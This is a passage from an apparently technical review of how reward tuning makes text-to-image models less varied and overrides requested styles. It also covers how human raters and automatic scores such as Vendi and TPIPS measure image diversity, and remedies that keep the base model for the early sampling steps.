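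Faces show a similar tendency. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that described a neutral scene and mentioned an emotion once, then scored the emotion in each picture with BLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. DanceFlux could still draw a strong pleasant emotion on request, scoring higher than FLUX.1-dev for happiness (0.61 against 0.50), but it scored lower for anger (0.27 against 0.51), fear (0.33 against 0.50) and sadness (0.36 against 0.48).

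Guo and colleagues also asked several models for anti-war art that showed the horror of war. DanceFlux produced a clean picture with an oddly warm mood, while Flux Krea and Nano Banana showed the horror. The researchers present these pictures only as examples, because they don't think anyone can measure social criticism objectively.

### Do the reward models penalise what the user asked for?

A tuned model learns from its reward, so Guo and colleagues tested the reward models too. They gave each one an unconventional caption and two pictures, one made from that caption and one from the original caption. They counted the reward model as right if it gave the higher score to the picture that better fitted the unconventional caption, and they left out ties.

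The emotion test started with a picture of a happy face, which Nano Banana edited to look angry, fearful or sad. The prompt asked for the negative emotion, and the reward model had to choose between the edited face and the original.

| Scorer | Unconventional captions | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
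| PickScore | 85% | – | – | – |
| CLIP | 91% | – | – | – |
| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |

HPSv3 chose the fitting picture only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. CLIP and BLIP did much better, although they are older and were not trained on people's preferences. Several of the reward models were built on CLIP or BLIP, so the captions can't have been too difficult for the reward models.

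The accuracy figures for CLIP and BLIP may overstate how well they match pictures to captions. The unconventional picture was the right answer in most pairs, so a scorer that always chose it would also have looked accurate. This imbalance doesn't explain HPSv3's errors, because it usually preferred the conventional picture when the caption asked for an unconventional one.

These results also fit the differences between tuned models. PickScore chose correctly far more often than HPSv2.1, and the model tuned on PickScore kept nearly all of its success rate, while DanceFlux lost a third. It would make sense for a reward that recognises unusual requests to do less damage, but two models with different base models and training aren't enough to establish a pattern.

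Only the negative faces in the emotion test were edited, so a reward model could score them lower if editing made the pictures slightly worse. Running the test in reverse, by editing sad faces to look happy, would help check for this. Still, HPSv2.1 chose the sad face 88% of the time and HPSv3 only 44%, so edit quality probably doesn't fully explain HPSv3's result.

### Scores for real paintings

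Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings, each with a factual caption written by a vision-language model. The paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, while Nano Banana's ordinary images averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of about 3. The captions matched the paintings according to an image–text matching model, so poor captions don't explain the gap. *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a 1904 painting by Henri Matisse, scored only 1.73, even though its prompt specified Fauvism, a movement known for unnatural colour, which the painting helped to start.

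One objection is that developers designed these reward models for generated images, so the models may score old paintings low only because they differ from those images. Guo and colleagues reply that if pictures that look like Fauvist paintings get low scores for any reason, training will discourage them.

That reply is only partly right, because GRPO compares images from the same prompt, so a style can survive even if all its scores are low. If a Fauvist prompt produces two Fauvist pictures that score 2 and 1, training favours the first and doesn't push the model away from Fauvism. The style is at risk when a glossy picture in the wrong style scores 8 for the same prompt. The low average for paintings makes this risk plausible, but the test with two pictures for each caption is better evidence because it measures the comparison that training makes.

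### House styles in newer models

A tuned model can override a requested style even when its reward includes a check on style. In their research on FLUX.2 [dev], Ban and colleagues combined a preference reward, trained on about five million votes, with a checklist of whether each image contained what the prompt asked for. Among 205 cases in which the tuned model failed, the two recurring faults were stray, garbled text and a drift toward cinematic photorealism when the prompt had asked for something else. For a prompt in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books, the base model drew a storybook picture and the tuned model drew something close to a photograph.

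Ban and colleagues don't say how many of the 205 failures involved this drift. They saw no clear sign of either fault when they tuned a different model, Ideogram 4, in a similar way.

The direction of the drift also differs between studies. Jena and colleagues' tuned models drifted toward cartoons, while FLUX.2 drifted toward photographs. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that each widely used reward has its own biases, although all fail to penalise structural defects. A test for house style should therefore include requests for photographs as well as for paintings and cartoons, since a model could pass only one half of the test.

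A program can easily detect a model's house style. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four leading open models the same 1,000 prompts about everyday objects and animals, with four seeds each. They trained a small neural network to tell which model had made an image, and it was right every time on subjects it hadn't seen. People choosing between two models were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

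Much of the signal comes from fine texture that people may not notice, and images with a distinctive texture can still be varied. But some of the differences are visible. When Peng and colleagues shrank the images to two pixels by two, leaving little except broad areas of colour and brightness, a network trained on the tiny images still identified the source 85% of the time. Automatic captions also revealed patterns that the prompts hadn't asked for. FLUX.2 [dev] tended toward warm backgrounds, HunyuanImage-3.0 toward sunlit ones, and Qwen-Image-2512 toward dark ones with a lot of green.

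These are default looks, because the prompts left the style open. The study doesn't show that Qwen-Image would fail to produce a bright background if a user asked for one. It also doesn't show that reward tuning caused these looks, since Peng and colleagues tested only finished models. Training data, network design and sampling settings could all produce a recognisable look.

### Is pleasing the majority a sound default?

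Most people who ask for a picture of a harbour probably want an attractive one, so a developer could argue that popular taste is a sensible default and that a few failed requests for ugly pictures are a minor drawback. The results for FLUX.2 partly support this argument. The tuned model that drifted toward photorealism still gained about 57 points on Arena, a site where people vote between pictures from two unnamed models. That lead corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons with the base model.

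Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists statistically, but argue that it describes an imaginary person and shouldn't overrule the real one who wrote the prompt. They compare an over-tuned model to a machine that sorts pineapples for popular flavour and throws out the sour ones, even when a customer has ordered one. They also point out that some art once considered ugly, including Fauvism, later became widely admired, and that satire and protest often need ugliness to work.

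The reply is convincing for explicit requests, because a default by definition applies only when the user hasn't asked for something else. Nano Banana's results show that a model can make an attractive harbour for one user and a grim one for another who asks for it. The reply is weaker for prompts that leave the look open, because the model has to use some look and a popular one will often be reasonable.

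The argument for majority taste also assumes that reward models measure that taste accurately. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), which introduces a reward fitted to individual users, reports that existing methods produced oversaturated, generic images and that people preferred the photorealistic images from its own method to the stylised "AI look". If that holds more widely, some variety is being lost without the gain in popularity that is supposed to justify the loss.

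## How can people judge the variety of a set of images?

People can judge variety well if they see several images from each model at once and know which attribute to compare. In the most carefully tested method, Albuquerque and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters look at two sets of eight images, count the distinct values of one named attribute in each set, and then say which set was more diverse. In a test with known answers, raters gave the expected answer 77.9% of the time with this method, but only 26.7% of the time when they judged sets of eight without a named attribute.

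### Roses and red flowers

To check their method, Albuquerque and colleagues needed image sets for which they already knew the right answer. They chose ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and colour or buildings and style. For each pair they made three sets of eight images with Imagen 3, a Google model. The flower sets were:

- eight roses, each in a different colour
- eight kinds of flower, all red
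- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

If the attribute is colour, the roses are as diverse as the mixed flowers, and both are more diverse than the red flowers. At one point the paper instead calls the red and mixed flowers equally diverse, but this contradicts its other expectations and appears to be a slip. Raters compared two sets at a time and chose one of four answers: the left set is more diverse, the right set is more diverse, they are equally diverse, or "unable to answer".

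When the question didn't name an attribute, raters gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. When raters also had to count the attribute's values, accuracy rose to 77.9% on sets of eight, but counting helped less with sets of four.

When no attribute was named, raters scored at what the team describes as chance level. These results mainly show that "more diverse" is ambiguous when two sets vary in different ways, not that people can't see variety. A rater who judged overall variety perfectly would call the mixed flowers more diverse than the red ones, which agrees with the answer key. The same rater would also call the mixed flowers more diverse than the roses, because they vary in both kind and colour, but that is an error under the key. The roses and the red flowers each vary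 in one respect, so the rater might call them equal, which is another error. If the three comparisons were equally common, this rater would score 33%, close to what the real raters scored.

The validation covers only ten concept–attribute pairs, so the percentages are rough. But the gap between 27% and 78% is too large to be explained by one or two unusual pairs.

### Why counting helps

A rater comparing two sets of eight has 16 images on the screen. If the rater relies on a general impression, irrelevant differences can easily affect the choice. For example, the rater might favour the set with more kinds of flower when the question is about colour. Counting the colours in each set makes the rater check every image for the relevant attribute and then choose by comparing two numbers.

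Raters' choices correlated closely with their own counts (0.88), mostly because the instructions told them to base the choice on the counts. The rise in accuracy from 53.3% to 77.9% is better evidence for counting.

Raters were most accurate with small sets, which is a reason to use four images, but small sets show less of what a model can do. A look that a model produces 10% of the time appears in 34% of four-image sets and 57% of eight-image sets. Albuquerque and colleagues chose eight images as a compromise, to show enough variety and have enough images for automatic scores without tiring the raters. Eight is also realistic, because image services typically show users four to eight pictures per prompt, according to Khanuja and colleagues.

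The counts show which set of images is more varied and by how much. If raters count six apple colours from a base model and two from its tuned version, the tester learns that the base model produced three times as many. In the DeepMind study's main data, the two counts differed by more than four values in about 24% of comparisons.

A count ignores proportions. A set of seven red apples and one green apple has two colours, the same as a set with four of each. Averaging the count over many sets partly corrects this, because a colour that a model uses only 5% of the time will be missing from about two-thirds of eight-image sets.

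Raters also need to know how different two values must be to count separately. A participant in the study by Khanuja and colleagues asked for different styles of yukata, a light summer kimono, and complained that the results were very similar in style and varied only in colour. Another rater might have counted each colour as a new style. The DeepMind raters received written instructions with worked examples, which can reduce such disagreements if the examples show how large a difference must be to count.

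### Chairs that looked alike

In one of the sets that was supposed to be diverse, the prompts asked for chairs in eight different materials, but every rater counted only three or four. Albuquerque and colleagues looked more closely and found that the chairs looked similar even where the prompts might have named different materials, such as metal, iron and aluminium.

The raters were arguably right and the answer key wrong, because the key was based on the prompts and the image model hadn't made every difference visible. The container prompts could cause the same problem, since they include both porcelain and ceramic, and both metal and stainless steel. Some of the apparent errors behind the 77.9% may therefore be faults in the key. The effect is probably small, because a rater who counts four materials in one set and one in the other still picks the expected set. A low count would cause an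 apparent error mainly when the key rates two sets as equally diverse.

Someone testing a tuned model could make the same mistake by assuming that eight different prompts produce eight different pictures. A model that tends to draw everything in one style might give the wooden, wicker and leather chairs the same smooth finish. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell how many materials they show.

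Some attributes also require knowledge that raters may lack. The team gave the same test to Gemini, Google's language model, and its newest version did about as well as the human raters on almost every pair except buildings and style. The team suspects that people's judgements of architecture depend heavily on their cultural background. A rater who can't tell Baroque from Romanesque will count too few styles in a set that contains both.

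### From single ratings to a comparison of models

For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used a language model to propose everyday concepts and an attribute for each, such as an apple and its colour or a coffee cup and its material. They checked the list by hand and removed five pairs whose attribute was hard to categorise, which left 86. They then compared five models in these steps:

1. Generate 20 images from each prompt with each model.
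2. Draw ten random sets of eight from each group of 20.
3. Show raters a set from one model beside a set from another, for all ten pairings of the five models.
4. Collect ratings from five people for each comparison and keep the most common answer.
5. Combine the ten comparisons for each concept into one result, so that each pair of models has one winner, or a tie, per concept.
6. Count how many concepts each model won, and use a binomial test to check whether the split differs from 50–50 by more than chance would explain.

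Twenty people gave 24,591 ratings, including those from the pilot runs, at an average of 32 seconds each, or roughly 220 hours of work. The full design would need 43,000 ratings (86 concepts × 10 pairings × 10 comparisons × 5 raters), so the team can't have collected every comparison five times as described.

The fifth step is important because the ten sets aren't independent. They all come from the same 20 images, and any two share about three images on average. If a model draws no green apples in its 20 attempts, none of its ten sets will contain one. Treating the ten comparisons as separate evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The binomial test avoids this by counting each concept once.

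However, the test treats a narrow win the same as a wide one, so eight colours against seven counts as much as eight against one. The test can show that tuning reduced variety for most concepts, but a tester needs the counts to say by how much. The team also ran ten tests at the 95% level, so one false positive among them would not be surprising.

Raters didn't judge whether the images matched the prompt, so a model could have been judged more diverse because it drew the wrong things. The team checked three of the five models with an automatic measure of prompt match. All three averaged 0.959 out of 1, although one was significantly more diverse than another. With such easy prompts, mistakes are unlikely to explain the differences in variety.

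Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, since no other model significantly beat either of them. DALL-E 3 significantly beat only Imagen 2.5, while Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5 did not significantly beat any model. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested. The results stayed the same when the team repeated the analysis with 74 of the 86 concepts, but with fewer than 74, some differences were no longer significant.

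### How much raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two ratings picked at random from the whole study differ 60% of the time, but two ratings of the same comparison differ only 12% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.8. In the DeepMind study, alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of models.

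People seem to agree more about variety than about taste. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) showed people two images of groups and asked which had more diverse people, which better matched the prompt and which they preferred overall. Over 1,971 judgements from 65 sessions, agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for diversity but 0.43 to 0.44 for the other two questions. The study concerned variety among the people within one image, and its method deliberately varies their race and gender, so the differences were probably easy to see. Variety across a set of images may be harder to judge.

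An early study found low agreement between people judging the quality of images in a grid. Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave two annotators grids of nine images that differed only in the seed. The annotators marked any image that was much better or worse than the rest, and their agreement was just 0.13. The study was small and used a much older image generator, but a test of variety would use the same kind of grid. The results of such a test can depend as much on the question asked as on the images.

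High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. All the raters counted fewer chair materials than the key listed, so they would all have been wrong if the key had been right. Agreement shows that a second group of raters would probably give similar answers. To find out whether those answers are correct, a tester needs some image sets with known values, ideally after confirming that people can see the differences.

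### Open questions and rating scales

Several teams asked an open question instead. Sorokin and colleagues asked which of two rows of images was more diverse. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues used prompts for single objects and asked which of two grids had more variety. Khanuja and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares these designs with the DeepMind study and an earlier one by Jena and colleagues.

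| Study | Images per side | What raters did | Amount of data | What the team compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and colleagues | 8 | Counted values of a named attribute, then chose a side | 20 raters, 24,591 ratings | Five finished models |
| Khanuja and colleagues | 4 | Scored variation in a requested respect from 1 to 10 | About 2,400 ratings | Their own tool and four alternatives |
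| Sorokin and colleagues | One row | Chose the more diverse row | 20 raters, 4,800 votes on three questions | A remedy and reward-tuned models |
| Jena and colleagues | 9 | Voted on diversity, quality and prompt match | 36 raters, over 1,500 votes | A remedy and reward-tuned models |
| Harrington and colleagues | 4 | Chose the grid with more variety | 80 prompts, 10 answers per pair of grids | Sets made with different choices of starting noise |

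The open question did badly in the DeepMind validation but gave clear results for Sorokin and colleagues. Their raters chose the remedy's images as more diverse 68.5 to 77.25% of the time, depending on the base model and the reward. These findings are compatible because the DeepMind sets pitted one kind of variation against another, while a collapsed model tends to repeat its subjects, poses and backgrounds together. An open question can detect this general collapse. It is less useful when a model has lost variety in one respect and kept it in others, and it doesn't show which kind of variety was lost.

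Sorokin and colleagues also asked separately which row matched the prompt better and which was more attractive. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, the remedy won 74.0% of the time on diversity but only 45.9% on visual appeal. If the team had asked only which row people preferred, it would have concluded that the remedy was slightly worse and missed the large gain in variety.

### Scoring variety and prompt match together

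Khanuja and colleagues have the best design for separating useful variety from mistakes. Three raters compared each pair of image sets. They saw the prompt and a user's request for variation, such as "season" for a picture of a mountain cabin, and scored each set on how much it varied in that respect and how well it matched the prompt. Raters could mark a request as not applicable if it didn't ask for variation, for example if it was a complaint about the images, and the team dropped requests that most raters marked this way.

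The team then counted wins in two ways. On variety alone, raters favoured its prompt-rewriting tool in 64 to 96% of comparisons, depending on the image model and the alternative. When a winning set also had to match the prompt at least as well as the other set, the range fell to 43 to 83%. If the team had asked only about variety, it would have missed the cases where the more varied set matched the prompt less well.

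A scale also works when the variety a user asks for is hard to count. One user wanted a comic-book panel with "crazy endings that would surprise them", and another wanted variety in a squirrel's size and colour, a helicopter's colour and the terrain. Raters can score how much a set varies in these ways even if they can't settle on a number of distinct values.

The scores are harder to interpret than counts, because one rater's 6 may be another's 4. Ordinary samples averaged 2.4 to 3.9 out of 10 and the tool's sets averaged 7.4 to 8.3, but raters always saw one of the tool's sets next to the alternative. A fairly repetitive set may look worse beside a very varied one, so a tester can't infer from these averages what the same samples would score next to a collapsed model's images.

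The team gives no figure for agreement between raters. They also split the study's 405 prompts across four image models and four alternatives, or about 25 prompts per combination, so the individual win rates are imprecise. Still, the tool had an advantage on variation in every comparison.

### Studies that test a remedy

Much of the human evidence on reward-tuned models comes from teams promoting a remedy for lost diversity. These studies can't show how much variety the tuning removed unless raters also see images from the base model.

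In one of the more careful studies of this kind, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts with both the tuned model and their remedy, using the same starting noise. For every vote, a web page picked nine of each model's 50 images at random, shuffled them and showed the two groups side by side, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky set. However, raters had to compare 18 images without a counting step. In the DeepMind test, the accuracy of raters who didn't count fell sharply when the number of images rose from four to eight.

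Participants could vote as often as they liked, and a few voted far more than the rest. When the team gave each person equal weight, the results hardly changed. The team took this as a sign that people largely agreed, but the same thing could happen if many people disagreed. For example, if frequent and occasional voters were each split 70 to 30, reweighting would leave the overall result at 70 to 30. Measuring agreement directly, with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, requires several people to judge the same images, which rarely happens when each vote uses a new set.

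Chen and colleagues included untuned FLUX in the study described earlier, but their raters picked a favourite from five models. Those votes don't measure the gap between any two models, because a model that was second best every time would get none.

### Adapting the method to tuned models and rare prompts

The counting method has not yet been used to answer this report's main question, because the DeepMind study compared finished models from different product lines and never compared a base model with its tuned version. A tester could make that comparison by using images from the two versions as the left and right sets, hiding which is which and swapping the sides at random.

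The prompts would need more work. Albuquerque and colleagues chose concepts that are common in everyday life and in image collections, and told the language model to leave out anything involving people. Testing with their list therefore wouldn't reveal the near-identical faces that Chen and colleagues found in tuned models, or show whether images stay varied when the subject is rare.

When the subject is rare, raters should count attribute values only among the images that show it correctly. Reference photographs, like those the *KITTEN* raters used, would help them remove incorrect images first. The photographs would also help raters judge attributes that require specialist knowledge, such as the plumage of an obscure bird.

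The tester should also report how often raters can't answer. One participant in the study by Khanuja and colleagues wanted clocks numbered from 1 to 24 and got only clocks with 12 numbers. The team notes that models often fail to depict rare concepts and specific products, even in ordinary samples. Leaving out failed prompts without saying so would make a model look better than it is.

Judging house style requires images from different prompts. A rater could look at one picture from each of eight prompts, such as a harbour, a portrait and a bowl of soup, and count the kinds of lighting. Raters in the DeepMind validation had a similar task with the mixed flowers, where they had to count colours while ignoring the kind of flower. Lighting is harder to sort into categories than colour, so a tester should try such counts on sets with known answers before relying on them.

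## Do automatic diversity scores agree with people?

Automatic scores agree only moderately with people about which of two image sets is more varied. In the main test of the Vendi score, the higher-scoring set matched people's choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement is better when the difference between the sets is large, so these scores can help find sets of near-copies. They are much less reliable for questions about one attribute, such as colour.

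### The Vendi score against human choices

Albuquerque and colleagues treated the human ratings from their five-model study as the correct answers. For each pair of eight-image sets, they calculated each set's Vendi score (the effective number of distinct images) and checked whether the set that raters had called more diverse scored higher. They left out pairs that raters had called equal.

Accuracy was about 65% overall and about 80% on the roughly 24% of pairs where the raters' counts differed by more than four values. These figures imply an accuracy of only about 60% on the remaining pairs. The raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement between them probably explains few of the errors.

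The 80% figure is hard to use in practice because it applies to pairs that people have already judged to be far apart, and a tester who has only the scores can't reliably identify those pairs. The team checked whether a small gap in scores meant that raters had called two sets equal. For a randomly chosen equal pair and unequal pair, the unequal pair had the larger gap less than 60% of the time.

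A weak score can still rank models correctly if its errors cancel out over many prompts. Suppose a base model is more varied than its tuned version for all 86 concepts in the study, and the score is right 65% of the time, independently for each concept. The base model would then score as more varied on about 56 concepts. The difference is significant in a binomial test if that number is at least 53, which would happen nearly 80% of the time.

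Consistent with this, the team reports that rankings based on the Vendi score never reversed a human result, although the scores distinguished some models that the human ratings didn't, such as Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1. The team's test for the scores considered the size of each difference, while its test for the human ratings counted only wins, which may explain part of the extra sensitivity. However, adding more prompts won't cancel systematic errors, which would arise if an embedding made glossy images seem more alike than people find them.

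### Why a score can find near-copies but miss a colour

The Vendi score depends on the embedding used to compare images. Albuquerque and colleagues tried three image-only networks: Inception and ViT, which were trained to classify photographs, and DINOv2. They also tried CLIP and another vision-language model, which combine the image with a text. The embeddings performed about equally well over all the model comparisons, but the image-only networks did best on the pairs with a wide gap.

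On the sets with known answers, such as the roses and the red flowers, ViT did best and Inception did poorly, despite Inception's good results on the model comparisons. According to the team, when a real model's images lack variety, they are usually almost the same picture. Inception largely ignores small differences, so it gives near-copies very similar embeddings. The sets with known answers vary one thing and hold another fixed, and a similarity score for the whole image mixes the two.

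The table uses invented values to show how this can reverse a result. In this example, any two red flowers have a whole-image similarity of 0.5 and a colour similarity of 0.95, while any two roses have a whole-image similarity of 0.7 and a colour similarity of 0.2.

| Set of eight | Vendi score, whole image | Vendi score, colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of red flower | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Roses in eight colours | 3.0 | 7.2 |

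A tester who wanted to know about colour would get the wrong answer from the whole-image score.

One possible remedy is to include text naming the attribute when computing the embedding. The team paired each image with a relevant question, such as "What is the color of the flower?", and, as a control, with an irrelevant one, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The relevant questions did not consistently work better than the irrelevant one, which suggests that the text had little effect on these embeddings.

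Asking a language model to judge diversity worked better. In the test described earlier, Gemini counted the attribute's values, then chose the more diverse set or called the two equally diverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate overall than the human raters, but the test was small and its answer key was imperfect.

### Training a similarity model on named attributes

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, trained TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), the attribute-specific measure that Khanuja and colleagues used. They collected its training data in four steps:

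1. A language model rewrote a caption into three versions that differed in several ways, such as a dog's pose, the lighting and the background.
2. FLUX.1-dev drew one image from each version, using the same seed.
3. GPT-5.2 looked at the three images and corrected the list of attributes that visibly varied.
4. Five people chose the odd one out for each attribute, or answered "can't tell".

The result was 24,342 groups of three images, about 257,000 combinations of a group and an attribute, and just over a million votes.

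TPIPS gives each pair of images a similarity, *s*. If images 2 and 3 are very similar in colour, people should choose image 1 as the odd one out. The predicted chance of that choice is

exp(*s*₂₃/τ) / (exp(*s*₁₂/τ) + exp(*s*₁₃/τ) + exp(*s*₂₃/τ)),

where a smaller τ makes the prediction more decisive. With similarities of 0.9 for images 2 and 3 and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other pairs, and τ set to 0.2, the chance is about 93%. Training brings these predictions closer to the votes.

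The team tested TPIPS on new groups of three, then on images from 17 other programs for tasks such as photo editing and 3D modelling. In the second test, people chose which of two images was closer to a reference in a named respect. The table shows how likely a randomly chosen rater was to agree with each method.

| Method | Odd one out | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |
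| LPIPS | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 70.7% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| Another rater | 67.5% | 89.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had to score one pair of images at a time. When they were given all three images together, Gemini reached 62.0% on the odd-one-out test and GPT-5.4 reached 77.9% on the reference test. Much of their deficit therefore came from scoring the images in pairs.

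A program can score higher than the figures in the last row. If four of five people choose the same image, two votes drawn at random match 68% of the time, but a program that always picks the majority's choice matches 80% of the votes. TPIPS therefore has more room to improve than its 2.8-point gap on the odd-one-out test suggests.

TPIPS has little advantage over DreamSim when the question doesn't name an attribute. When raters chose which image differed most overall, TPIPS matched them 66.5% of the time and DreamSim 65.1%. This supports using DreamSim in the earlier before-and-after tests of reward tuning, which measured overall variety.

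A set of images that looks varied overall can seem much less varied when judged on a single named attribute. In tests by Khanuja and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium led Qwen-Image by 0.51 effective images with DreamSim, but by only 0.26 with TPIPS on the attribute users had asked to vary. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that much of the model's extra variety was not the kind users wanted.

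TPIPS can't fully separate an attribute from the subject. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare images with a picture of two ducks by number of objects, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things. Their tests also compare two or three images at a time, so they don't establish how often a Vendi score calculated from TPIPS would match people's choices between whole sets.

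### Variety that the Vendi score leaves out

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the Vendi score with measures of specific kinds of variety. The team generated 160,000 images of ten everyday subjects, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about each subject and its background, and rated how wealthy the scene looked and how well maintained the subject was. They then measured how evenly the answers were spread.

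The Vendi score had a correlation of 0.56 with variety in the subject's features, such as a house's roof and walls, but only 0.06 with variety in maintenance. Its correlations with variety in background and wealth were also below 0.56.

FLUX.1-dev's subjects averaged 4.73 out of 5 for maintenance, so nearly all of them looked pristine, but pristine subjects can still vary in other features, such as the kind of roof on a house. Reward tuning often makes pictures more polished, so a tuned model could stop drawing worn or damaged things without much change in its Vendi score.

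These correlations compare one automatic measure with another. People checked Gemini's output on single images but didn't judge which sets were more varied. On those images, Gemini's answers about visible features matched the majority answer 86% of the time, and its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for maintenance. The correlation of 0.06 therefore means that the Vendi score and the maintenance measure capture different things, but it doesn't show that people would agree with either one.

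### A perfect correlation from 20 comparisons

A small human study can make a score look better than it is. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for whether an image has a given attribute, and a spatial version, R-SaD, that compares where objects appear in generated and real images. For each of 20 kinds of object, 29 people looked at nine real photographs and two sets of nine generated images, and chose the set whose diversity better matched the photographs. The majority choice counted as the human answer.

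R-SaD had a perfect correlation of 1.0 with the human answers. RA-CLIPScore itself reached only 0.60, close to the 0.53 for LPIPS.

The study collected 580 votes but made only 20 comparisons. A score that matched the majority 86% of the time in the long run would still match it in all 20 comparisons about 5% of the time. With 20 comparisons, a correlation of 0.60 has a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.8, so the study can't show whether RA-CLIPScore is better than LPIPS.

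How the team chose the comparisons is a bigger problem. They picked objects with clear spatial biases, and in each comparison they picked one of the two models for its high R-SaD value. The study therefore tested R-SaD where the score already indicated a large difference. A fairer test would use objects and models chosen without looking at the score.

### Looks that appear only once or twice

The standard Vendi score gives little weight to uncommon images in a set. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, therefore define a family of scores,

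(Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where the λᵢ are the same eigenvalues as before and the standard score is the limit as q approaches 1. A smaller q gives more weight to uncommon looks. If a set has 17 copies of one red apple and three completely different apples, the standard score is 1.8. With q = 0.1 the score is 3.7, much closer to the four looks that a person would count.

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend values of q from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, but values this low magnify trivial differences. Four images with a pairwise similarity of 0.99 get a standard score of 1.05, but 2.9 with q = 0.1. To find near-copies, a tester should use the standard score or a higher q. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an infinite q for detecting duplicates, which makes the score 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

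### Which questions still need human raters

A tester can use whole-image scores to search thousands of prompts for near-copies. DreamSim distances or a standard Vendi score with Inception or DINO embeddings are reasonable choices. No study above measured how many collapsed sets such a search would miss, so a person should look at a sample of the sets that pass as well as those that fail.

Testers still need human judges to confirm that tuning caused no loss of variety, because the scores were poor at identifying equally diverse sets. They also need them when two models differ only slightly, or when the extra variety might be mistakes. For a named attribute, TPIPS or a language model that counts values could reduce the work, but the tester should first compare its results with human counts on some of the same images.

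### Rare concepts

None of these studies tested whether diversity scores match people's judgements on rare concepts. Albuquerque and colleagues deliberately chose common ones, and Basu and colleagues used subjects such as chairs and dogs. Pasarkar and Dieng call an item rare if it is uncommon within a set, so even an ordinary item such as a green apple can be rare.

Diversity scores may well be less accurate for rare concepts, because the CLIP results from Udandarao and colleagues suggest that embeddings may represent these concepts poorly. If an embedding barely distinguishes one small brown snake from another, real differences between pictures of wormsnakes will hardly affect the score. If it mainly captures the background, pictures of the same snake in the same pose on leaves, sand and rock will score as diverse.

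Testing the base model with the same prompts removes this error only if the error affects both models equally. It may not if the tuned model has replaced the wormsnake with a more familiar species that the embedding represents well.

A tester can first check an embedding on real photographs, using one set of eight near-identical views of an okapi and another set of eight that vary in pose and setting. If the resulting diversity score doesn't show that the second set is clearly more varied, it isn't suitable for generated okapis either.

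## Can variety be kept without losing quality, and when do users want it?

Ordinary reward tuning often loses more variety than it needs to, so a better method can improve both variety and quality. Several methods do so on automatic scores, and a few leave the model more varied than it was before tuning. The human evidence comes from small studies, most of which compare the new method with a collapsed model but not with the base model. Users ask for variety, but they want to choose what varies, and someone with an exact request may not want any.

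### When the trade-off is real

In the harbour example, a model that draws only watercolours earns an average reward of 1.00 and has one look. The β = 1 model earns 1.06 and has an effective number of 2.98 looks. The watercolour model lost variety without gaining reward, and better training could raise both.

Near the maximum reward this is no longer possible. A glossy painting gets the top score of 2, a watercolour gets 1 and a photograph gets 0, so a model can average 1.9 only if at least 90% of its images are glossy paintings. A remedy that beats a tuned model on both variety and reward therefore proves that the tuned model lost variety unnecessarily, but the trade-off may still apply closer to the maximum.

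A model can also lose the last few points of reward without getting worse, if those points come from extra gloss that people don't like.

### Starting with the base model

An image's layout forms in the early denoising steps, so one way to protect variety is to use the base model for those steps and the tuned model later. Jena and colleagues make the change gradually, in a method called annealed importance guidance (AIG). At each step both networks estimate the noise, and the sampler uses

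γ · (base estimate) + (1 − γ) · (tuned estimate),

where γ falls from 1 to 0 as the image forms. Sorokin and colleagues switch abruptly from one model to the other. Users can adjust either method for each image, while every strength of KL penalty that Jena and colleagues tried took 32 GPU-hours of training. The drawback is having to keep two sets of weights.

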